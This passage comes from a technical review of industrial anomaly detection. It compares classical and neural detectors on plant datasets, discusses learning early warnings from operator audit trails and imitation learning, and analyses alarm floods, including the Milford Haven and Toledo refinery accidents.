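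The noise alone could greatly delay detection. The number of independent readings needed to detect a shift in an average grows with the square of the noise, so five times the noise requires 25 times as many readings, and twenty times the noise requires 400 times as many. A shift that is obvious within a minute on a quiet signal could take hours to confirm on a noisy one.

All three causes are plausible, but a comparison between two different plants can't show how much each contributes. Someone could test the third by adding realistic noise to the simulator's readings and measuring how far the scores fall. The difference in feedback control also looks overstated. Hartung and colleagues describe the simulator as often running without feedback control, but in their supporting material they present its normal readings as typical of a plant under such control. The simulator's controllers also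 hide at least one fault almost completely.

Contaminated training data may be a fourth cause. The group counted 20 per cent of the training samples as abnormal for water, 24 per cent for butanol and 4 per cent for the fuel additive. The detectors did best on the fuel additive, which had the cleanest training data, but three datasets are too few to prove a link.

The group rules out labelling errors as an explanation because it knows when each fault began and ended. That is true of the faults it caused. For those that arose naturally, Muraleedharan and colleagues searched the data for unusual patterns and labelled them partly using the operator's practical experience. If such a fault had been developing for an hour before anyone could see it in the data, that hour would be labelled normal. A detector that detected the fault early would then be penalized for false alarms, which is a problem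 for a test of early warning.

The Straubing data also contain no drift as slow as the steam valve's six-week creep. The 28 runs lasted less than a day on average, and gradual changes in this plant take tens of minutes. A detector could do well on every run and still miss fouling. One that catches fouling could also do poorly on these runs, because the averages that reveal a six-week trend are of little use for a fault that is over in an hour.

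### Data from working factories

The Straubing recordings belong to a larger collection, which *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) presents as the first set of real chemical process data for testing such detectors. The collection also includes laboratory runs and labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. The BASF data are valuable because they come from a plant run for production rather than for an experiment. However, BASF keeps some details of the process confidential, so an outsider can count the faults that a detector missed but may struggle to work out why it missed them.

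In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues (2026) had data from 118 production machines in use, which make a product in several stages of varying length and order. They trained their detectors on the first two months of new machines' operation to keep the effects of wear out of the training data. They then tested the detectors on 46 complete runs, 22 of which people had labelled as abnormal.

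The results look excellent for neural networks, with six kinds of autoencoder averaging F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.99. An isolation forest, a classical method that flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, averaged 0.12 and never found more than four of the 22 abnormal runs.

But the team chose the autoencoders' thresholds using the labels of the test runs, so their scores are the best these detectors could have achieved, as the paper acknowledges. The isolation forest evidently did not have the same help, because it scored only 0.12. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 would have scored at least 0.65, the result of flagging all 46 runs. The forest also received only summary statistics for each run, which omit the order of events. The autoencoders are probably better suited to machines like these, but the gap between 0.12 and 0.99 exaggerates their advantage.

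### Detection with few false alarms

A control room has to limit how often a detector raises false alarms, and F1 does not set that limit. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, therefore starts by fixing a false-alarm budget, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. Each detector could flag at most one normal sample in a thousand, or about three a day. Blakely then measured the share of disturbed samples that each detector flagged.

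He tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on records from a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143 signals. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks and came in four levels of severity. The table gives second-level results for four disturbances that resemble ordinary faults. Each figure is from the best detector of its kind.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, sodium loop |
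| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting sensor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sensor losing precision | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

On the sodium loop, the best classical detector flagged essentially every disturbed sample for seven of the nine disturbances, while the neural detectors never scored above 0.12. On both plants, neither kind of detector noticed when old normal readings were substituted for live ones, as expected, because the logs then look just as they do in normal running.

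Some of the low figures are better than they look, because a detector that flags a tenth of the samples in a long disturbance may still bring it to an operator's attention. A detector that scores 0.01 is much less likely to do so.

Limit alarms barely detected the milder disturbances. Blakely checked the sensors against fixed limits, as an ordinary alarm system would. For the typical disturbance, the check flagged no samples at the first three levels of severity and 11 per cent at the fourth. It raised no false alarms. The limits came from the plant's past readings, and the milder disturbances were designed to stay within them. An early warning would be useful while readings are still within limits, and simple classical detectors provided one.

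The detectors caught different faults, so a plant that installs only one may miss faults that another would catch. One of the classical detectors responds to changes between successive samples, and on four disturbances it separated disturbed from normal readings perfectly. It did no better than chance when a signal shifted by a constant amount, because the differences between samples stayed the same. It also scored a frozen sensor as healthier than a working one, because a frozen sensor's readings never fluctuate. A PCA detector, which compares levels, caught the frozen sensor easily.

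### Classical methods or neural networks?

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperforms classical methods on real data. Blakely found the opposite, but the two results are closer than this summary suggests.

In the main comparison at Straubing, the best deep-learning score is 0.624 and the best classical score is 0.562. However, the deep-learning score uses the best of 26 methods for each dataset, while the classical score uses the same method for all three. The best single deep-learning method scores 0.590, and some of its lead could be luck, since there were 26 deep-learning methods and only four classical ones. In the supporting tables from Hartung and colleagues, the four classical methods average 0.548, which is within the range of the deep-learning groups (0.482 to 0.564). The classical group ranks first on the precision–recall measure.

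The Straubing data show a near tie, so the neural detectors' very poor results on the sodium loop need explaining. Blakely tested only two neural detectors, an autoencoder and a forecaster, and chose their settings once without tuning. Hartung and colleagues tried many settings for each method. This difference in tuning alone could explain much of the gap.

The measures can also rank detectors differently. Suppose that 36 per cent of samples are abnormal, as in the fuel additive data. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them while flagging 10 per cent of normal samples has an F1 of 0.81. One that catches 40 per cent while flagging 0.1 per cent of normal samples has an F1 of 0.57. The first has the higher F1, but the second is clearly better for a control room. The first might catch almost nothing if its threshold were raised to meet Blakely's budget.

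The faults differed too. At Straubing they happened in a physical plant whose controllers reacted to them. Blakely added his disturbances to recorded data, so no controller responded and their effects did not spread through the plant. Such disturbances are departures from a fixed state, which PCA and T² are good at finding.

Steady operation helps them as well. Blakely divided the sodium loop's record into segments, of which 96.4 per cent were steady and none was a start-up or a shutdown. He expects the order to reverse in plants that change state often, where a detector has to learn several kinds of normal operation, but his data don't test this. The results of Krasnikov and colleagues fit that prediction, but their comparison was too uneven to settle the question. Steadiness can't be the whole explanation, because the Straubing team also removed start-ups and shutdowns, although its normal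 readings varied more.

Blakely tested the detectors on a period inside the one they had trained on. This might have favoured neural networks, which can fit their training data more closely, but he did not measure the effect. The overlap matters more for the classical detectors' near-perfect scores, because those scores do not show how well the detectors would work on later data.

### When the plant has moved on

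A detector tuned on one period of normal operation can raise far more false alarms in a later one. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five detectors on SWaT, the water treatment testbed. They set each threshold so that 1 per cent of the normal training readings exceeded it. In the later test recording, four of the detectors flagged about 80 per cent of the normal readings. The fifth, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3 per cent. They did not establish what had changed in the plant.

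Three of the four noisy detectors still gave a randomly chosen attack reading a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one more than 80 per cent of the time. For two of those three, the main problem was the threshold, which an engineer could reset. An F1 score calculated with a threshold chosen on the test data would have hidden this problem.

Refitting detectors on recent data often made them worse. Shi and colleagues updated what each detector treated as normal every hour, using a recent 12-hour window and pausing the updates when alarms were frequent. Of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset they tested, four improved and 11 got worse. The largest decline was in the detector that had needed no help on SWaT. Its chance of ranking an attack reading above a normal one fell from 89 to 52 per cent, close to guessing. A long attack, like slow drift, can become part of the recent data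 that the detector learns as normal.

Updating the model helped on average only when the team first checked whether the old model still fit the data. The check used the whole test recording to decide whether to update, which would not be possible during live operation.

### No operator in the comparison

None of these studies measured whether a detector matches an experienced operator. Hartung and colleagues scored how well detections overlapped with labelled faults, and they point out that ordinary F1 does not measure how long a detection takes. Krasnikov and colleagues judged each production run as a whole, so a detector could be right about a run without giving a warning in time. Blakely did compare his detectors with a limit alarm, but he had no record of a person watching the same signals.

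*Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) notes that operators still have a role in detecting anomalies, even though nearly all industrial control systems include automatic detection. Nobody has tested operators on the same data, so we don't know whether they would score far above an F1 of 0.53.

The Straubing plant would have been a good place to record when an operator first notices a fault. For the faults they caused, Muraleedharan and colleagues labelled the period before the fault was visible in the data separately from the period after, so it is possible to measure how long a detector takes to respond to the first visible trace. When someone closed the feed valve, a colleague at the screens who had not been told could have noted the time they first became suspicious.

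## Learning from what operators did

A detector trained only on readings has no information about when an operator became suspicious, but the audit trail has some. If an operator cuts a column's feed rate at three in the morning, with every reading inside its alarm limits, he probably saw something that worried him. He may not be able to explain what it was, but the audit trail has the time of the change, and the historian has the readings that led up to it. An early manual change can therefore serve as a label on the data, meaning roughly "something was wrong here".

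Manual changes are a noisy label for early suspicion, because operators also change setpoints to switch products or to help a technician test a valve. If a crew makes 200 manual changes a week and five of them follow an early suspicion, someone has to find those five before a model can learn much from them.

### From an audit trail to a recommendation

An audit trail is a long list of single events, so an engineer first decides which events belong together. Dörgő, Varga and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Operator 4.0, Increasing Production Efficiency and Reducing Operator Workload*, did this with about four months of alarms and actions from a delayed coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil residue, at the Danube Refinery in Hungary. Operators take roughly 20 seconds to react to something new, so the team treated actions within ten seconds of each other as one response. An episode ended after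 more than four minutes without an action. The team used a further one-minute window to include the alarms that came before the actions and the effects that followed.

This produced more than 5,000 episodes containing almost 10,000 groups of actions. About 17 per cent of the groups included one control, and 9 per cent included both that control and a second one, so operators who used the first also used the second more than half the time. The team ignored the order of actions within a group, because operators often do the same things in a different order.

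A one-minute window suits a response to an alarm but is far too short to capture a slow drift, such as the six-week change in the fouled exchanger's steam valve. A model needs a much longer window to learn what prompted an early action.

The next step is to match each episode to the state of the plant before it. Schmidt and colleagues at ABB calculate moving averages of the signals just before an episode and compare them with the long-term averages. Any signal that differs by more than a threshold becomes a candidate cause. They then group similar episodes and use a workflow-mining program to work out the usual order of steps, leaving out those that operators rarely took. An expert checks the result. When the same state recurs, the system offers the workflow to the operator, who can accept it and follow the steps in a sidebar. Their example is handling a burner in a waste incinerator.

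The comparison covers only signals that are part of the episode. If an operator opens a steam valve because a temperature elsewhere is slowly rising, the method will probably miss the temperature unless it is also part of the episode. This seriously limits the method's ability to learn early cues, because operators often respond to a worrying reading by adjusting something else.

Schmidt and colleagues developed the method on six months of data from a power plant, but they give no figures for how often the workflows were right. They say that how to judge a mined workflow still needs research.

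### Checking mined responses against known ones

In his master's thesis, *Identifying procedural automation opportunities in the process industry using pattern mining*, Van der Hoorn (2023) looked for the usual response to each alarm at two units of a Shell refinery in Rotterdam. He used plant drawings and a statistical test to pick out the events related to an alarm, then searched for sequences that recurred after it. He tested the method on ten alarms whose correct response he already knew from documents and staff.

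For eight of the ten alarms, the most common sequence was the correct response, but operators followed each correct sequence exactly in only 10 to 30 per cent of the relevant cases. Much of that variation was harmless. For one alarm, the most common sequence accounted for 18 per cent of cases, and including sequences that differed from it by one step raised the share to about half. The method failed for two alarms. The most common response to one included an extra step, and operators mostly just muted the other.

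The thesis also used pattern mining to find knowledge in the logs that the documents lacked. Shell's documentation recommended using one of three controls when the pressure before one stage of a compressor rose too high. Operators rarely did this, and instead raised the flow through the compressor with a different control, then lowered it again once the alarm had cleared. Collins calls this kind of unwritten knowledge relational.

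Other patterns made sense only after van der Hoorn asked the staff. After one fan alarm, some operators slowed the fan and others sped it up. Staff explained that the fan resonates at a certain load, so a change in either direction stops the resonance. A model that predicts the average response might recommend no change, which would leave the fan resonating. Another alarm kept sounding because operators overfilled a vessel to have enough oil for a later procedure.

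Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues, in *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, score how reliably one event follows another. If n(AB) is the number of times B comes directly after A, and n(BA) the number of times A comes directly after B, the score is

[n(AB) − n(BA)] / [n(AB) + n(BA) + 1].

If operators opened a valve directly after an alarm 30 times and the reverse order occurred once, the score is (30 − 1)/(30 + 1 + 1), or about 0.91, just above the team's threshold of 0.9. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps rare pairs from scoring highly, so a pair seen only once scores 0.5.

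The score measures order, not whether the response was good. In a log of 13,917 events from an industrial plant, the team found a case where operators opened a valve, which cleared one low alarm, and changed the alarm limits, which cleared two more. There may have been a good reason for changing the limits, but if it was a bad habit, a system that recommends common responses would recommend it to every shift.

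Van der Hoorn and Hu's team studied responses to alarms. Van der Hoorn chose alarms because they mark a clear starting moment and often have a documented response. An early action based on a suspicion has no clear starting moment or documented response, so his result of eight out of ten does not show that mining can recover what operators notice before an alarm.

### The test on data from Draugen

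ABB later made workflow mining part of a larger system, the Augmented Operator, which it began developing in 2020 with OKEA, the company that operates the Draugen oil platform off Norway. As Tan, Schmidt and colleagues describe it, one part of the system looks for anomalies and another looks for their causes. The system suggests what to do based on workflows mined from the audit trail, a "what-if" model predicts whether the action will work, and a search tool finds similar past events.

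The what-if model exists because ordinary process simulators typically run only five to ten times faster than the plant. If the process takes an hour to settle, an operator has to wait 6 to 12 minutes to see the effect of one change. For Draugen, the team trained a neural network to forecast, ten minutes ahead, how changing the speed of a main water-injection pump would affect the signals that can trip the system.

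The team also tried the search tool on records of pump trips after which an operator had restarted the pump several times. The tool used the readings to find similar trips in the historian, but the cause came from old service reports, where people had already worked it out and recorded it. By questioning a language model that searched those reports, operators learned that low suction pressure had caused the repeated trips.

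Tan and colleagues call the tests successful, but they do not report the error of the ten-minute forecasts, how many of the retrieved trips were actually similar, or whether operators did better with the system than without it. They also do not describe any check of the workflows mined from Draugen's audit trail. Kotriwala, Tan and colleagues write in *Plant Operator Support using Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that the system was "validated on data from the Draugen oil field", which is a weaker claim than saying it helped a crew on shift.

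### Predicting the operator's next action

Imitation learning trains a model to predict an expert's action from the state of the plant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes its simplest form, behaviour cloning. The data are pairs (xₖ, uₖ), where xₖ is the state at moment k and uₖ is what the expert did. An engineer fits a function π, usually a neural network, whose predictions π(xₖ) come as close as possible to the real actions, for example by minimising

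Σ (uₖ − π(xₖ))².

Such a model could give early warnings without controlling anything. If it predicts that an experienced operator would step in now, and nobody has, the prediction can serve as an alert.

Companies already use models that imitate operators to help control plants. NTT Communications' *AI Solution to Assist the Operations of Complex Chemical Plants* describes one, sold since April 2022, that was trained on operators' past actions. It reports that the model matched operators "with extremely high accuracy" in tests, but gives no figure. Even a high figure could be misleading. If operators leave a valve alone in 99 minutes out of 100, a model that always predicts no change is right 99 per cent of the time but never gives a warning. The company also concedes that a model that copies operators can hardly do better than manual operation.

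Cloned controllers have a known weakness: they get worse when the plant enters states that the demonstrations did not cover. Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration*, studied this problem using a simulated reactor and added a simple correction based on proportional control, where the adjustment grows with the distance from the target. This can help keep a reactor on target, but it doesn't supply the missing examples of how an operator recognises a rare fault.

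In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Technology Contributing to Imitation and Know-How Visualization*, Nakagawa, Ono and colleagues (2022) try to recover the expert's aims as well as the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a measure of success that would explain the expert's actions. They then display what the model has learned so that people can try to read the expert's know-how from it.

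Cloning a control program is easier than cloning an operator, because engineers know exactly which inputs the program uses and it always gives the same output for the same inputs. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained a network to imitate a program that adjusts a nuclear reactor's output to follow demand. Even so, they warn that accurate imitation does not guarantee safety once the model is part of a plant.

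### When the logs lack the operator's reason

An operator may have acted on something that no instrument recorded, such as a smell or a phone call. The log then contains the action but not the reason for it, and a model trained on the log may associate the action with a reading that happened to change at the same time. Hu and colleagues separate the actions that control systems usually store, such as moving a valve, from those they usually don't, such as talking to colleagues, checking notes and thinking.

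*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how an imitator can fail by relying on a misleading input. In one of its simulated tasks, an ant-like robot must cross a windy maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so the imitator learns to follow it. When the wind changes, the imitator steers into walls. Across the tasks, standard methods failed to learn any useful behaviour. The paper's methods, which leave out misleading inputs such as the compass, reached 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average.

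That result depended on two conditions that a plant may not meet. The remaining inputs, such as the robot's position and speed, still contained enough information to steer by, and the researchers had a diagram of what influences what. Although engineers have a diagram of a plant's pipes and controllers, nobody has a diagram of an operator's reasons for acting.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that may help by inferring from the recorded history part of what only the expert could observe. For example, a model might infer from an hour of slightly falling flow that a pump is running rough, which an operator would hear. More history won't help if the operator smells a small leak that changes no reading.

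### When the model learns the consequence

An imitator can also mistake an effect of the expert's decision for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well but drives badly. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

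Ordinary tests can miss the mistake. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game, where one driving model received the car's past positions and another did not. The model with past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). More data does not necessarily help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem, however much data there is. The paper describes this family of failures as a continuing hazard of imitation learning, because no remedy for one case has yet been shown to work for another.

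The same thing could happen in a control room. In an invented example, a controller holds the level at the bottom of a column at 50 per cent by moving an outlet valve, and the high-level alarm is set at 70. From midnight, a strainer in front of the outlet pump slowly blocks. The controller keeps the level at 50 by gradually opening the valve from 45 to 57 per cent. At 02:10 the operator notices that the valve has opened further than usual. She switches the loop to manual at 02:14 and opens the valve further. She starts the spare pump at 02:20, and the alarm never sounds.

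An engineer later trains a model to predict whether an operator will start the spare pump within the next ten minutes, and one of its inputs is whether the loop is in manual. The archive contains 40 pump starts. In 36 of them, the operator switched the loop to manual shortly beforehand, which operators rarely did at other times. The model can therefore predict those 36 starts from the switch alone, without using the valve data. On this night it would raise its alert at 02:14, four minutes after the operator became suspicious.

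A driving model with this fault crashes, but a monitoring model might score well for years because operators keep supplying the clue when they switch the loop to manual. The fault would show only if the crew came to rely on the model and stopped checking the valve. Nobody would then make the switch, and the model would raise no alert.

The engineer can largely prevent this by using only data from at least half an hour before the first logged action. For this episode the data would end at 01:44, when the valve had reached about 55 per cent, so the model would have to learn from the valve. The data could still include the effects of earlier actions that the control system doesn't log, such as a field operator adjusting a hand valve.

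### When success removes the evidence

Data from the same night would also mislead a model trained to predict alarms. The operator was right about the strainer and acted in time to prevent an alarm, so the two hours when the valve was creeping would count as normal running in the training data. Crews that are better at catching a fault leave fewer examples of it in the alarm log.

Treating every early intervention as a sign of trouble would capture this episode, but also the needless interventions. If, for example, 60 of 100 early interventions were justified and 50 of those prevented an alarm, the logs would show ten interventions followed by an alarm and 90 followed by none. Those outcomes alone wouldn't distinguish the 50 interventions that prevented an alarm from the 40 that were needless. For this episode, a work order recording that fitters found a blocked strainer would show that the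 intervention was justified, but nobody may have written one.

If the operator had watched the valve for two hours and decided to leave it to the day shift, there would be no action to use as a label. A model trained on actions would then learn that an experienced operator sees nothing wrong with a valve creeping open.

### Whose habits does the model copy?

Operators on different shifts respond differently to the same situation. *HOFLON* (2025) says that start-ups and product changes have historically relied on experienced operators' tacit knowledge, and that operation varies because this knowledge is hard to standardise. If one crew steps in when a valve reaches 56 per cent and another waits until 62, a model trained on both may learn to act at 59, which neither crew would choose. It may also use the time of day to infer which crew is on duty.

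*Managing the unexpected* cites an experiment that illustrates how much operators differ. Researchers at Halden, a research facility with a simulated control room, estimated operators' mental workload from speech, alarms and use of the controls. Their models were right 61 per cent of the time for crews and about 72 per cent when trained for a single operator.

Operators' bad habits are a harder problem, because a model that copies them gets a better score. For one alarm in van der Hoorn's data, the most accurate prediction would have been that the operator mutes it. An engineer could train the model only on logs from the most respected operators, but that leaves fewer examples of faults that are already rare.

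### Predicting which responses will fail

Operators' actions can also provide information about the operators. For *Managing the unexpected*, published in August 2025, 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant during three faults, and the analysis covered 87 of the volunteers. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. They worked with four levels of support, from a basic alarm system to an AI assistant. The researchers used data to predict whether a person's response would fail, relying on records that a real control system could supply, such as the number of alarms acknowledged and displays opened.

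Their best model was right 89.5 per cent of the time and caught 78 per cent of the failures. But most responses succeeded, so always predicting success would have been right 72 per cent of the time. A better comparison uses the difficulty of the fault, because nearly everyone coped with the easiest fault and most people failed at the hardest. By the model's estimates, predicting failure for the hardest fault and success for the other two would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. The operators' behaviour and the other inputs together therefore added seven or eight percentage points.

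The number of alarms was the most informative input, followed by which fault occurred. There was no detectable connection between how quickly people first reacted and whether they failed. The alarm count covered the whole exercise, so the accuracy figure does not show how early the model could have predicted a failure. Each measurement began with a fault that would set off alarms, and few participants were experienced operators. The study shows that control-system records contain some information about how well a person is coping, but this is not the same as what an expert notices before an alarm.

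### Notes, marks and replays

Shift notes and operators' answers to direct questions can supply some of what the logs lack. A model trained on these as well as the logs might be much better, but its success would not show that the logs alone were enough.

A note such as "feed pump sounds rough, keep an eye on it" records a suspicion even if nobody touched the pump. Language models can now read thousands of such notes and turn them into a table of equipment, symptoms and dates, which an engineer can align with data from the historian. Written records vary in quality, from the incident journal in *Narrow and Deep* to the thin maintenance exports in *Plant Memory*.

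The main difficulty is knowing when the operator first suspected a problem. If he writes the note at the end of a twelve-hour shift, the suspicion could date from any point in the shift. He may also describe an early sign whose meaning he understood only after the alarm. An engineer should therefore use only notes completed before the first alarm, and count how many named the right equipment and how many were not followed by a fault.

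Marking a trend on the screen would give a more precise time. The Draugen search tool already lets an operator select part of a trend and search for similar ones. One more button would let the operator mark that part as suspicious, which would take a few seconds and record worries that led to no action. Another could mark a part that looks odd but has a harmless explanation. Engineers could later use the marks to test a detector, provided they had not trained it on them.

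In a think-aloud replay, an engineer plays back the records of a past shift and asks an operator to say what he is looking at and what worries him. The replay should stop before the outcome is known. The operator's account may still be wrong, as in Polanyi's electric-shock example, so the engineer should also record which displays the operator opens and when he says he would step in.

A replay also allows an experiment that is impossible on a running plant. The engineer can show the operator the night of the blocked strainer twice, once with the loop in automatic and once with the display changed to show it in manual. If the operator is equally worried both times, the loop's mode didn't cause his worry, and the engineer can remove it from the model's inputs. De Haan and colleagues propose similar questions for their driving example, where setting the brake light on or off would show that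 it doesn't affect the expert's braking.

They chose the questions by training models that relied on different inputs, then asking the expert only about the situations where those models disagreed most. This needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than the standard method of repeatedly asking the expert. Their tests used simple control tasks and video games, so they don't show how many questions a control room would need. But van der Hoorn needed only a few conversations with staff to learn about the resonating fan and the overfilled vessel.

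## What alarm logs and alarm floods can teach

Every alarm has a name and a time stamp, whereas nobody can be sure when an operator first became suspicious. A model can use the order of alarms to identify the upset under way, and a tester can measure a warning's lead time by how long before the first alarm it came. But alarm logs contain very little about the hours before the first alarm, when an experienced operator may already have been worried.

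### What an alarm log holds

*A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators’ Response* (Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues, 2021) describes the alarm log of an ammonia plant. Each entry has 39 attributes, but the time, the source and a status code are enough to identify it. The source is the instrument or piece of control logic that raised the alarm, such as LI315, the level indicator in loop 315. The status code shows whether the reading has passed a high or low limit or a second, more extreme limit, or whether the instrument has failed. The log gets another entry when the operator acknowledges the alarm and another when the reading returns to normal.

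Acknowledging an alarm only silences it. The log does not show what the operator then did about the problem, if anything.

### How one fault becomes a flood

One fault can set off many alarms because each alarm monitors a single reading, and the readings affect each other. If the pump that feeds a distillation column stops, the feed flow drops below its limit. The level at the bottom of the column then falls, the temperature there rises, and so on until five or six alarms have sounded. Each alarm is correct, but the operator has only one problem to fix. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in ALS EPICS Event Logs* (Sulc, Hellert and Hunt, 2025) reports that one fault at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, can generate thousands of log entries within seconds.

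Badly set alarms add to the noise. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly in a short time. Suppose the heated tank from the earlier example settles at almost exactly 75 °C, its low alarm limit. Every small dip sets off the alarm, and at one dip every 20 seconds it will sound 4,320 times in a day. Engineers can stop this with a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the tank is back above, say, 76 °C. They can also add a delay, so the alarm sounds only if the temperature stays below the limit for a set time.

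The usual targets for alarm rates come from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), draws on both. It defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

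| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The first target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess a problem, act on it and see the reading recover. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that EEMUA 191 calls for fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Safety Centre used the third edition of EEMUA 191, but PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that a fourth had been released.

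An allowance of one alarm every ten minutes comes to 4,320 in a 30-day month. The chattering tank alarm would reach that total in a day.

### Milford Haven and Toledo

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 workers. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The screens gave operators no overview of the process, and there were so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. The refinery also tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down.

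The false valve indication would have been a problem for a model too. If the logs showed the valve as open, a model could have detected the error only by checking that entry against other readings, such as the flow through the valve.

A more recent accident happened at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that one control room console received 3,712 alarms in the twelve hours before the accident. The flood began at about seven in the morning and let up for only two ten-minute periods. In the last two hours, the console received between 24 and 281 alarms in each ten-minute period.

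That evening, naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but the control room operator did not radio the crew outside until 6:17. The console received 55 alarms in that time. The level alarm's colour marked it as high priority, but evidently that did not make it stand out enough. Two workers opened valves to drain the drum onto the ground, and both died when the vapour ignited at 6:46.

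A monthly average could have hidden this flood. If the console had raised no other alarms that month, 3,712 alarms would have averaged 0.86 per ten minutes, which is within the target. Twelve hours of flooding is about 1.7 per cent of a month, which misses the 1 per cent target but doesn't count as poor. The CSB therefore asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes ISA-18.2, to add targets for the length, alarm count and peak rate of individual floods. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the society agreed and gave a timetable, but had not completed the change by May 2025. According to a separate CSB summary, the refinery's new owner now analyses its floods daily and monthly.

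### Recognising a flood from its first alarms

If a plant has had the same upset before, a program may be able to recognise it from the order of the alarms. An engineer first removes the chatter, for instance by dropping any alarm that repeats within a minute. Each flood then becomes a short, ordered list of alarms, which the program can compare with lists from past floods. Floods with the same cause rarely match exactly, because an alarm may be missing or an unrelated one may appear. The program therefore aligns the lists, allowing gaps, as biologists do with DNA sequences.

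In an invented example, a past alarm flood followed the failure of a column's feed pump. A new flood shares four of its alarms, lacks its high-temperature alarm and ends with an alarm from an unrelated analyser fault. Each matching alarm scores +2, and each alarm that appears in only one flood scores −1.

| Past flood | Low feed flow | Low level | High temperature | High pressure | Low product flow | – |
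| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New flood | Low feed flow | Low level | – | High pressure | Low product flow | Analyser fault |
| Running score | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The final score is 6 out of a possible 10. Without gaps, only the first two alarms would have matched, because the missing temperature alarm shifts all the later ones out of position.

To find the best alignment, the program calculates S(i, j), the best score for the first i alarms of the past flood and the first j of the new one:

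S(i, j) = max { S(i−1, j−1) + 2 if alarms i and j match, S(i−1, j) − 1, S(i, j−1) − 1 }.

It starts from S(0, 0) = 0 and works up to S(5, 5), so two five-alarm lists need only 36 values.

Suppose the archive also has a flood from a cooling-water failure, with alarms in the order high pressure, high temperature, low product flow, low level, low feed flow. Both this flood and the pump failure share four alarms with the new flood, so a program that only counted shared alarms would rate them equally. But only two of the cooling failure's four shared alarms can be matched in order, so it scores −2.

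The program can compare a new flood with past ones before the flood ends. After three alarms, the new flood scores 5 against the beginning of the pump failure and at most 0 against the beginning of the cooling failure. At the peak rate in Toledo, three alarms would have arrived in about six seconds.

Real floods can be hard to match to past ones. Noise may swap the order of two alarms a second apart, so a good program should allow swaps between nearly simultaneous alarms. If an engineer changes an alarm's limit, that alarm will come earlier or later in every future flood. Several upsets can also overlap, as they did in Toledo, and then no single past flood will match the whole list of alarms.

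Part of an alarm list may still match an earlier one. The same Toledo drum had overfilled with naphtha in 2019, but according to the CSB, the company did not effectively communicate that incident to the control room operators. A program that compared short stretches of alarms might have pointed the operators to the 2019 incident, if the refinery had kept that alarm log and enough of the same alarms had sounded in the same order. An experienced operator who had been on shift in 2019 might have made the same connection.

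### Predicting whether an alarm will come back

Tamascelli and colleagues trained a model on the ammonia plant's log to predict how alarms would behave after an operator acknowledged them. The plant is an upper-tier site under the European Union's Seveso rules, which cover sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. The log has 26,473 entries from July to November 2017, most of them recorded around the time of a total power failure that forced an emergency shutdown.

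The team found 119 acknowledgements that were followed within 30 minutes by another alarm from the same source. They trained the model, which combines a linear formula with a neural network, on two-thirds of the log. They tested it on the remaining 8,824 entries, which included 41 of the acknowledgements they wanted to predict.

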